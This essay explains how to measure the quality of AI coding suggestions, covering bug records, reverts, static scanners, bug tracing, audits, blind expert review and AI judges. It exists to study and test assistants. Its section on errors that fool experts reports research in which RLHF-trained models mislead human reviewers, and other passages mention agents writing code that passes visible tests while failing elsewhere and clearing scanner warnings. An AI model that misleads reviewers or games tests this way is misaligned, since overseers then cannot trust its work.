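
Instead of sorting every edit by its purpose, a company can count the problems that people reported or repaired. Most software teams already record bug reports, bug fixes and reverts, which undo an earlier change. But a bug gets into these records only if somebody finds it:

recorded bugs = bad suggestions accepted × share that somebody later finds

When people check less, they find a smaller share, so the records can improve while the code gets worse.

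At the start of the running example, users accept 60 bad suggestions per 1,000 shown. Suppose people later find half of them, which gives 30 recorded bugs. In Case A, they still find half. In Case B, users who lowered their standard may also check less after accepting, and find only 35%:

| | Bad accepted | Share found later | Recorded bugs | Recorded bugs per 100 accepted | Bugs nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
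| Start | 60 | 50% | 30 | 10.0 | 30 |
| Case A | 50 | 50% | 25 | 7.1 | 25 |
| Case B, same later checking | 82 | 50% | 41 | 11.7 | 41 |
| Case B, weaker later checking | 82 | 35% | 29 | 8.2 | 53 |
| Case C, errors also harder to find later | 110 | 35% | 39 | 11.0 | 71 |

In Case B with weaker checking, users accept more suggestions and the company records fewer bugs per acceptance, just as in Case A. But the number of undiscovered bugs rises from 30 to 53. The recorded rate falls in Case B whenever people find less than about 43% of the bad suggestions. In Case C, the recorded rate rises by only a tenth, even though the share of accepted suggestions that are bad rises by more than half.

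The records can also make code look worse than it is. A company that buys a new scanner or starts paying outsiders for bug reports will record more bugs even if its code is no worse.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* shows how this problem arose at one software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

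The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

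The researchers found no clear increase in reverts or repairs, which we might expect if less human review let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among developers who adopted AI. Pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label were no more likely than others to lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes.

The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. They put little weight on it as a measure of quality because it depends on the review process, which had changed. A company that used merges as its acceptance rate would have seen a small fall while human review became much thinner.

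The researchers see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that growth in the number of pull requests dilutes the revert share, that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that their short-term measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

### How much the reverts and fixes can show

The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by 40% and all pull requests per developer by 80%. If reverts made up 3% of a developer's pull requests at first, they would make up about 2.3% afterwards, even though there were more of them. The share is a reasonable measure of the risk in each change, but the number of reverts is a better guide to how much disruption the team has to deal with.

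Rapid growth also lowers the share when repairs arrive late. The company's volume grew nearly 9% a month on average. If every revert came two months after the original change, dividing this month's reverts by this month's pull requests would make the rate look about 15% lower than it was. Many reverts come sooner, so the error is probably smaller.

The revert figures are also limited because they count pull requests that are themselves reverts, not pull requests that somebody later reverted. After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests were almost seven percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this may only mean that developers tend to undo changes by hand.

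In other projects, developers did not consistently revert agents' commits more or less often than human ones. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The same comparison for another agent, OpenHands, gave 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans.

The test for follow-up fixes is more careful. For each merged pull request, the enterprise researchers checked whether its author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labelled pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be followed by a bug fix within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, which suggests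 that the developers were simply busier. In a direct test, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest rise in fixes. The result also depends on comparing percentage points. Fixes started out less common than features (45.5% against 58%), so in relative terms they rose by about 12% and features by 8%.

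A larger problem is that nearly half of all pull requests had a "follow-up fix" within a week, whether or not the fix was related to them. The test also misses repairs by colleagues and anything found after two weeks. Because it compares AI-labelled pull requests with others from the same months, it would not detect a general decline in checking that affected both.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times overall, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell which.

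The revert share may also have stayed stable for benign reasons. Automated reviewers may have caught errors before merging. After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, so people were not approving them without scrutiny.

The study makes an obvious collapse in quality unlikely, since broken releases would have forced people to revert changes no matter how little of the code they had read. It provides much less evidence about errors that cause no trouble for months or that people find only by looking for them.

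### Scanning code automatically

Static analysis tools look for problems in code without running it. They apply the same rules to every file, so their results don't depend on whether the programmer was paying attention.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned 302,579 commits with explicit marks of AI authorship from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They scanned each affected file before and after the commit, matched old warnings that had only moved to another line, and counted a warning as new only if it concerned a line the commit had changed.

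Of the 484,366 new issues found, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may not break anything. Correctness issues made up 6% and security issues 4.7%. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. A company that tracked only the total could therefore miss a rise in security issues, the most serious kind.

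Totals can also depend on a few commits. The 28,931 correctness issues came from only 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of those analysed, an average of more than 17 issues each. Comparing the share of commits with at least one serious issue is safer than comparing total issues.

Some of the examples show that a real bug can go unfixed for weeks. In the Firecrawl project, the agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. GitHub Copilot made a similar mistake in Intel's librealsense, and a maintainer fixed it after three weeks. Counting only follow-up fixes made within 14 days would have missed both bugs.

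Liu and colleagues checked a sample of their scanners' warnings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real issues. The sample contained only code that the scanners had flagged, so it can't show how many problems the scanners missed. The study has no human-written comparison, because the researchers doubted that they could identify code written without any AI help. It shows that some problems in AI-written code survive, but not whether such problems are becoming more common or whether people would have written fewer.

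*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar repositories that did not. After adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by about 30% relative to the comparison group, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 42%.

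Much of the increase in warnings and complexity happened because the projects had more code. In a second model that accounted for growth in the codebase, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The unadjusted increase in warnings still matters to anyone who has to deal with them, but it doesn't show that each piece of code became 30% worse. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the size of the effects may have changed too.

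Scanners can also miss functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing. Most would not flag "count--" where the programmer needed "count++", because both are valid code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs were among the types researchers reported most often. It also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors easy to fix but had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings and omitted edge cases.

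This is a serious weakness in Case C, where the new errors look more plausible. An agent may also run the scanner itself and remove every warning before a user sees the code. Warnings would then fall sharply, but mistakes about what the user wanted would remain.

### Tracing a bug to its origin

To compare bug rates before and after an update, a company has to know which change introduced each bug. The usual method is the SZZ algorithm. It starts with a commit that fixed a bug and lists the lines the fix changed or deleted. It then finds the earlier commit that last wrote each of those lines and treats that commit as the source of the bug.

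Tracing a bug to the line that caused it works well when the fix corrects a wrong line. But if an assistant leaves out a permission check, the fix only adds lines, so there is no wrong line to trace. Both *AgentSZZ* (2026) and *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), which explore using AI agents for this kind of tracing, cite earlier research on such "ghost commits". If an update makes the assistant less likely to write wrong lines but more likely to omit necessary ones, the number of traced bugs will fall even if the total stays the same.

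Tracing can also attribute a bug to the wrong change. If a programmer reformats a faulty line, the algorithm may attribute the fault to the reformatting. If a fix includes unrelated tidying, the algorithm can flag lines that were never wrong. It can also flag changes that were correct when written and became wrong only when the requirements changed.

Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler method on a very large scale. They checked how often an AI agent had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it, then divided that share by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI commits preceded bug fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding assistant.

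The researchers tested this shortcut on 357 cases, and its results matched line-by-line tracing 99% of the time on whether a person or an AI had introduced the bug. The shortcut attributed 2% of the cases to AI (about seven), and line-by-line tracing attributed 1.1% (about four). With so few AI cases, the 99% match is weak evidence that the shortcut works, because attributing every bug to a person would have matched just as often.

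The ratios also leave out bugs that agents repaired. Khosravani and Mockus classified 55.4% of Claude Code's commits as bug fixes, so the omission could be large. AI-written code was often newer, so people had less time to find its bugs.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, combined SZZ with a keyword search for bug fixes. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI released its Codex agent in May 2025 and data collection ended that November, so people had at most about six months to find bugs in that agent's work. Like the other tracing studies, this study can count only bugs that somebody fixed.

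### Deciding what counts as a fix

Tracing starts from a list of fixes, and errors in that list carry through to the result. Khosravani and Mockus searched commit messages for keywords. On a sample of 288 commits, 91% of those they labelled as fixes really were fixes (the precision), and they found 82% of all the fixes (the recall). The number of labelled fixes is therefore:

labelled fixes = true fixes × recall / precision

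With these figures, the method counts about 90 fixes for every 100 that developers make. This undercount barely affects a comparison between two periods if the error stays the same. But suppose an assistant starts writing clearer commit messages, and recall rises from 82% to 95% at the same precision. The count of fixes would rise by 16% even if developers fixed no more bugs than before.

Something similar may have happened at the company with the doubled output. The researchers could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests by title and other clues, but only 63% of the rest. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the label. That shift alone could have raised the number of recognised fixes by up to a fifth. It can't easily explain a 2.6-fold rise, and among the pull requests the researchers could classify, AI-labelled ones were still more likely to be fixes. But AI tools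 may also describe the same work differently, for example by calling a small improvement a "fix".

Fixes can create new problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scans code before and after agents' bug-fix pull requests to look for issues the fixes introduced. The study treats the scanner's warnings as signs of risk, not proven bugs.

### Making two periods comparable

Every accepted suggestion needs the same follow-up time, such as 90 days. Each bug or fix counts toward the date when the user accepted the suggestion, not the date when somebody reported the bug, so a June fix for code accepted in March counts toward March.

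Liu and colleagues instead checked issues of all ages against the latest version of each repository. They found that 21.3% of issues less than three months old were still present, compared with 28.2% of those three to six months old and 22.8% of those over nine months old. The oldest issues were no less likely to remain than the newest, even though people had had more time to remove them. The age groups may have contained different kinds of projects or issues, or teams that removed an issue may have usually done so within weeks of its introduction.

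The company should report bugs per accepted change as well as the total. Bugs per line are less reliable, because an assistant that takes twice as many lines to write the same function will appear to have halved its bug rate.

The main problem is that people may look harder for bugs in one period than in the other, even with equal time and a sensible denominator. The company therefore needs to search for bugs the same way in both periods. It can retrieve the code exactly as users accepted it in each period and run the same version of the same scanner on both sets. If the scanner catches 20% of bad suggestions, it will flag 4% of accepted suggestions at the start of the example, 2.9% in Case A, 4.7% in Case B and 6.3% in Case C.

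These figures rank the cases correctly only because the scanner catches the same share of errors in each case. If it catches just 9% of the more plausible errors in Case C, it will flag 2.8% of accepted suggestions, and Case C will look like Case A.

A fixed set of tests can catch some errors that scanners miss, because tests check what the code does. They are most useful for recurring tasks, such as calculating a refund or checking a password. The company should write the tests before the update and hide them from the assistant, since an agent that can see them may write code that passes them but fails elsewhere. Older code may need small adjustments before newer tests will run on it, and the company should check that these adjustments don't fix the bug.

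Incidents reported by people outside the team are also useful, because a customer whose payment fails will complain however closely the programmer read the code. The number of complaints depends on how many people use the software, so the company should allow for growth in use. It also needs a lot of data. If one bad suggestion in 100 causes an incident that customers report, 100,000 suggestions shown would lead to about 60 incidents at the start and 82 in Case B, and even that difference could be due to chance.

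### An audit with constant effort

The most direct solution is to draw a random sample of accepted suggestions from each period and have auditors search them for bugs. The auditors should spend the same time on similar changes, say 30 minutes each, and use the same tools and definition of a bug. They have to examine every suggestion in the sample, including those nobody has complained about.

If auditors find 80% of the bad suggestions in both periods, they will find bugs in 16% of accepted suggestions at the start. That share falls to 11.4% in Case A and rises to 18.8% in Case B. By the formula used for planted errors, the company would need to audit about 880 suggestions per period to detect the change in Case A and about 2,900 in Case B. In Case C, the share rises to 25.1%, and about 300 suggestions per period would be enough if the auditors found the new errors as easily as the old ones.

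The audit can also show whether the team has become worse at finding bugs. Suppose the auditors examine all 300 suggestions accepted at the start and find 48 bad ones. The team's records contain 24 of those 48, so the team has probably found about half of all the bugs. It has recorded 30 bugs, which suggests a true total of 60 (30 / 0.50).

In Case B with weaker checking, the auditors find 66 bad suggestions, and the records contain 23 of them, or 35%. Dividing the 29 recorded bugs by this share gives an estimated total of about 83, close to the true total of 82. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches.

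These small numbers are only an illustration. To distinguish a discovery share of 50% from one of 35%, the auditors would need to find about 170 bad suggestions in each period, which means examining roughly 1,000 accepted ones. They should begin after the 90 days, because if they report bugs earlier, the team will fix them and nobody will know whether the team would have found them on its own.

The method assumes that the team is no more likely to find a bug the auditors found than any other bug. But both groups will tend to notice the obvious bugs, so the team's records will contain a larger share of the bugs the auditors found than of all bugs. The method will then overestimate how thorough the team is and underestimate the total number of bugs.

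## Asking experts who do not know which model or period they are judging

An audit of accepted suggestions can estimate how many errors users let through, but not how many good suggestions they rejected. To estimate π, H and F together, a company needs experts to grade rejected suggestions too. In a blind expert review, qualified people grade a mixed sample without knowing which model wrote each suggestion, when it appeared or what the user did with it.

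### Setting up the review

The company takes a random sample of all the suggestions it showed in each period. For each one, it restores what the user could see at the time, including the file, the other open files and any description of the task. The experts should also be able to run the code.

The company then removes anything that reveals a suggestion's origin. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although its reviewers were AI models. For each of three rounds of review, the researchers shuffled 64 pieces of work and gave each one a new code. They also blacked out file paths that would have identified the experimental condition.

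The experts should not see the programmer's name or rank either. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that the supposed author's seniority biased code reviews, but a label saying that the author had used AI did not. The researchers shuffled four pieces of code among four invented engineers, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

Experts who know that a user accepted a suggestion may be more likely to call it good. A similar problem arose in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the form people used to check an AI judge's verdicts also showed them those verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that this makes people more likely to agree with the AI, but their sample was too small to measure the size of the effect.

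Two experts independently grade each suggestion by the same written standard, such as "does what the programmer intended and needs no correction". A third settles any disagreement. Suggestions from both periods are shuffled together, so that if the experts become tired or more lenient halfway through, the change affects both periods equally.

If the company repeats the review every few months, its experts cannot judge all the suggestions in one batch, and their standards may drift, as exam markers' do. The company can check for this as testing programmes do, by mixing 100 suggestions from the first review into a later one. If the experts called 40 of them good the first time and call 55 good now, they have become more lenient.

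Some clues will remain, such as longer comments from a new model. The company can ask the experts to guess which period each suggestion came from. If they are right much more than half the time, they are not really blind.

### Estimating π, H and F

Suppose the experts grade 400 suggestions from each period and make no mistakes. The company then looks up what users did with each one:

| | Good | Good and accepted | Bad | Bad and accepted |
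|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 96 | 240 | 24 |
| Case A | 200 | 120 | 200 | 20 |
| Case B | 160 | 107 | 240 | 33 |
| Case C | 160 | 96 | 240 | 44 |

At the start, π is 0.40 (160/400), H is 0.60 (96/160), and F is 0.10 (24/240). Users accept 140 suggestions in each of the three cases, but the experts' grades distinguish the cases.

If the experts graded only accepted suggestions, the company would face the selective labels problem again. It would not know how many good and bad suggestions users had rejected, so it could not calculate an acceptance rate for either group.

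A sample of 400 per period is large enough to detect Case A. The standard error of the change in π is:

√(0.40 × 0.60/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/400) ≈ 0.035

The rise of 0.10 is nearly three times as large, and the review would detect it about 80% of the time. Changes in F are harder to detect because only bad suggestions count towards it. Detecting the rise from 10% to 13.7% in Case B takes about 1,200 bad suggestions per period, as it did with planted errors. To find that many, the experts would have to grade about 2,000 suggestions per period. Case C needs only about 450.

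The company can roughly halve the 2,000 by grading equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Accepted errors are scarce in a random sample (24 of 400 at the start), and the estimate of F depends heavily on them. The logs contain the overall acceptance rate, so the company can restore the true proportions afterwards:

π = acceptance rate × good share of accepted suggestions + (1 − acceptance rate) × good share of rejected suggestions

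At the start, this gives 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.229 = 0.40.

### What expert mistakes do to the estimates

Now suppose the experts are right 90% of the time, on good and bad suggestions alike, and their mistakes are unrelated to the users' mistakes. Of 1,000 suggestions at the start, they call 580 bad. Of those, 540 are bad, and users accepted 54 of them. The other 40 are good, and users accepted 24 of them. The measured F is 78/580, or 13.4%, instead of the true 10%.

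In Case A, there are more good suggestions for the experts to mislabel. They call 500 suggestions bad, and users accepted 75 of those, so the measured F rises to 15% although users behave exactly as before. The other estimates shift as well:

| | Measured π | Measured H | Measured F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 | 52.9% | 13.4% |
| Case A | 0.50 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| Case B | 0.42 | 59.4% | 17.4% |
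| Case C | 0.42 | 54.0% | 21.2% |

The experts' errors hide part of the improvement in Case A and make users look slightly more lenient.

Having a third expert settle disagreements helps a lot if the experts err independently. Two such experts would disagree on 18% of suggestions, and with a third to decide those, the panel would be correct about 97% of the time. The measured F would then be 10.9% at the start and 11.4% in Case A.

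The company can also correct the estimates with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (measured π + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good suggestions that the experts call good, and specificity is the share of bad ones that they call bad. Here the formula gives (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40, which is correct. To correct H and F, the company applies the formula separately to accepted and rejected suggestions. The experts call 74% of accepted suggestions and 28.3% of rejected ones good, and the formula corrects these shares to 80% and 22.9%. Accepted bad suggestions are then 6% of everything shown and rejected bad ones are 54%, so F is 6/60, or 10%.

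The formula requires the company to check the quality of a subsample of suggestions more thoroughly, for example with extensive tests or a panel that has no time limit. If this subsample is very small, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to an AI judge's verdicts about film recommendations, with only three checked examples of one type, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

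Even if the experts' accuracy is known exactly, the correction magnifies chance variation. Dividing by 0.80 raises the standard error of the change in π from 0.035 to 0.044, so the company would need about 600 suggestions per period to detect Case A as reliably as before.

Each period also needs its own checked subsample. Suppose in Case C the experts find the new errors harder to recognise, and their specificity drops from 90% to 80%. They then call 48% of suggestions good. If the company still assumes a specificity of 90%, it gets a corrected π of 0.475 and concludes that the suggestions have improved. With the correct specificity of 80%, it gets 0.40.

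Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large such an error can be when the judge is an AI model. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With one shared calibration for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because no correction can make up for a judge that poor.

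Researchers sometimes apply error rates to cases they have not checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct an AI's count of how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The sample used to measure the AI's error rates contained no pairs of human reviews, but the researchers assumed the same rates held for those pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

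### How far experts agree

Experts may agree less often than two people who are each right 90% of the time. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts labelled 60 code-review comments as identifying a bug, making a valid suggestion or being noise. Pairs of experts gave the same label 48% to 75% of the time. Judging comments differs from judging code, and three categories leave more room for disagreement than two, but a company should not assume without checking that its experts are right 90% of the time.

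How much experts agree depends on what they judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures agreement among people who rated summaries of code. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python when people judged whether a summary covered the right content, but between 0.56 and 0.62 for conciseness and fluency. A written standard should therefore score correctness separately from style, so that disagreement about style does not obscure a change in the number of working suggestions.

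METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how consistently experts judge whole pull requests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four active maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests in which AI models had tried to resolve real issues from those projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions by running tests, and most of the pull requests had passed those tests.

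METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. The rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because the reviewers could not run the usual automatic checks and the projects' standards may have changed since the original merge. On average, they rated the human solutions about 90% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

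To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the benchmark score. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so the gap may differ in size for current assistants in ordinary use.

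METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%, which is correct only if maintainers never accept a bad solution. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, the model with a raw rate of 34% would score 41% instead of 50%. The 68% comes from only 47 solutions, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Even without false acceptances, the model's adjusted score could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

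How the gap changed over time was harder to measure than the gap itself. The maintainers' acceptance rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A company comparing two periods faces the same difficulty, because a review that measures quality well at one date may still be too small to detect a change.

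### Errors that fool experts too

Blind review is least reliable in Case C, because an error that looks right to users may also look right to experts. Suppose the experts mistakenly judge as good the 50 additional errors per 1,000 suggestions that users accept in Case C, but judge every other suggestion correctly. The measured π rises from 0.40 to 0.45, H rises to 64%, and F rises only from 10% to 10.9%. The company would conclude that the update improved the suggestions half as much as in Case A, although they were no better than before.

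Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on errors of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from an automatic stand-in for human ratings. For programming, the researchers rewarded a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

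Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs from after the training, although the share of correct programs had hardly changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students wrongly approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

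The students were at least as careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. A company that looked only at review time and the number of tests would have seen no sign of this problem.

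In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to judge answers about a long passage. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward used in training, but correctness again barely improved. The false-acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether the training was realistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code for the passage task cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards never received the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

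They repeated the training for one version of the passage task, using a newer model, the full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the level expected from guessing, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

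In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long inputs is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to avoid it. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The criticism makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it does not affect the narrower finding that people who worked just as hard accepted many more errors from one model than from another, as in Case C. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. A model trained on acceptances, like Cursor's, learns from that kind of feedback.

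No later replication of the human study has settled the matter, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a test where the model advised shoppers, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. The study measured the model's language and did not test whether people accepted more wrong answers.

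Polish can also mislead reviewers even when the model has had no special training. The people who judged AI answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and they reported being overwhelmed by the work. Experts in a blind review therefore need better ways to find errors than users have. Wen and colleagues could tell which programs were wrong because they had an average of 34 prepared tests per problem. A company can likewise give its experts tests and more time, and require them to write down what the code does before they grade it.

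### What the user wanted

Experts also don't know what the user was trying to do. A function that sorts customers by name may be flawless, but it is a bad suggestion if the programmer wanted to sort them by date.

This can reverse the result of a review. Suppose the new model in Case A improves only by guessing users' intentions better. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, 100 that used to be sound code for the wrong purpose now do what the user wants. Experts who cannot see the purpose would have called those 100 good both times, so they measure a π of 0.50 before and after the update. But the measured H rises from 50% to 60%, because users had rejected most of the 100 and now accept them as often as other good suggestions. The company would conclude that its users had become more willing to accept the same quality of work, when the assistant had improved.

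The code the user eventually wrote would often make the purpose clear, but it would also show the experts whether the user had accepted the suggestion. Task descriptions written beforehand are safer. Right after a suggestion appears, the company can also ask a random sample of users what they were trying to do, and show the experts only their answers. Experts should be able to mark a suggestion as impossible to judge, and the company should report how often they do this in each period.

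### AI judges

Expert time is expensive. If each judgment takes ten minutes and two experts grade every suggestion, grading 400 suggestions from each period takes about 270 hours of expert time, and grading 2,000 from each takes more than 1,300 hours. An AI judge can grade thousands of suggestions for far less money.

Recent models can be accurate judges on at least some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from a benchmark with known preferences. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average accuracy was 71% on 300 pairs from another dataset.

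A panel of AI judges adds less than its size implies, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the three models on the first benchmark, the correlation between errors (ρ) was 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than one judge alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

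AI judges may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models' answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same error. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some of their correct answers as wrong. An AI judge could therefore miss part of an assistant's improvement if the assistant becomes more accurate than the judge.

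The bias can also go the other way. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge's scores for answers to business problems correlated with human scores more closely than the humans' scores did with one another. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, so a company that relied on it could overestimate the effect of an update.

The company can use an AI judge on a large sample and have experts grade part of it blind. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

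π = experts' good share in the subsample + λ × (AI's good share in the full sample − AI's good share in the subsample)

The weight λ is smaller when the AI's verdicts predict the experts' verdicts poorly. Suppose the experts rate 40% of the subsample as good, while the AI rates 46% of the subsample and 48% of the full sample as good. With λ equal to 1, the estimate of π is 40% plus the 2-point difference between the AI's two figures, or 42%. The AI's tendency to rate too many suggestions as good cancels out because it raises both figures.

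The experts still have to grade a separate subsample for each model. In Fiedler's tests, an improved version of this method was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen formula. It correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen on the biology questions, but overestimated the gap at about 15 points instead of 5.
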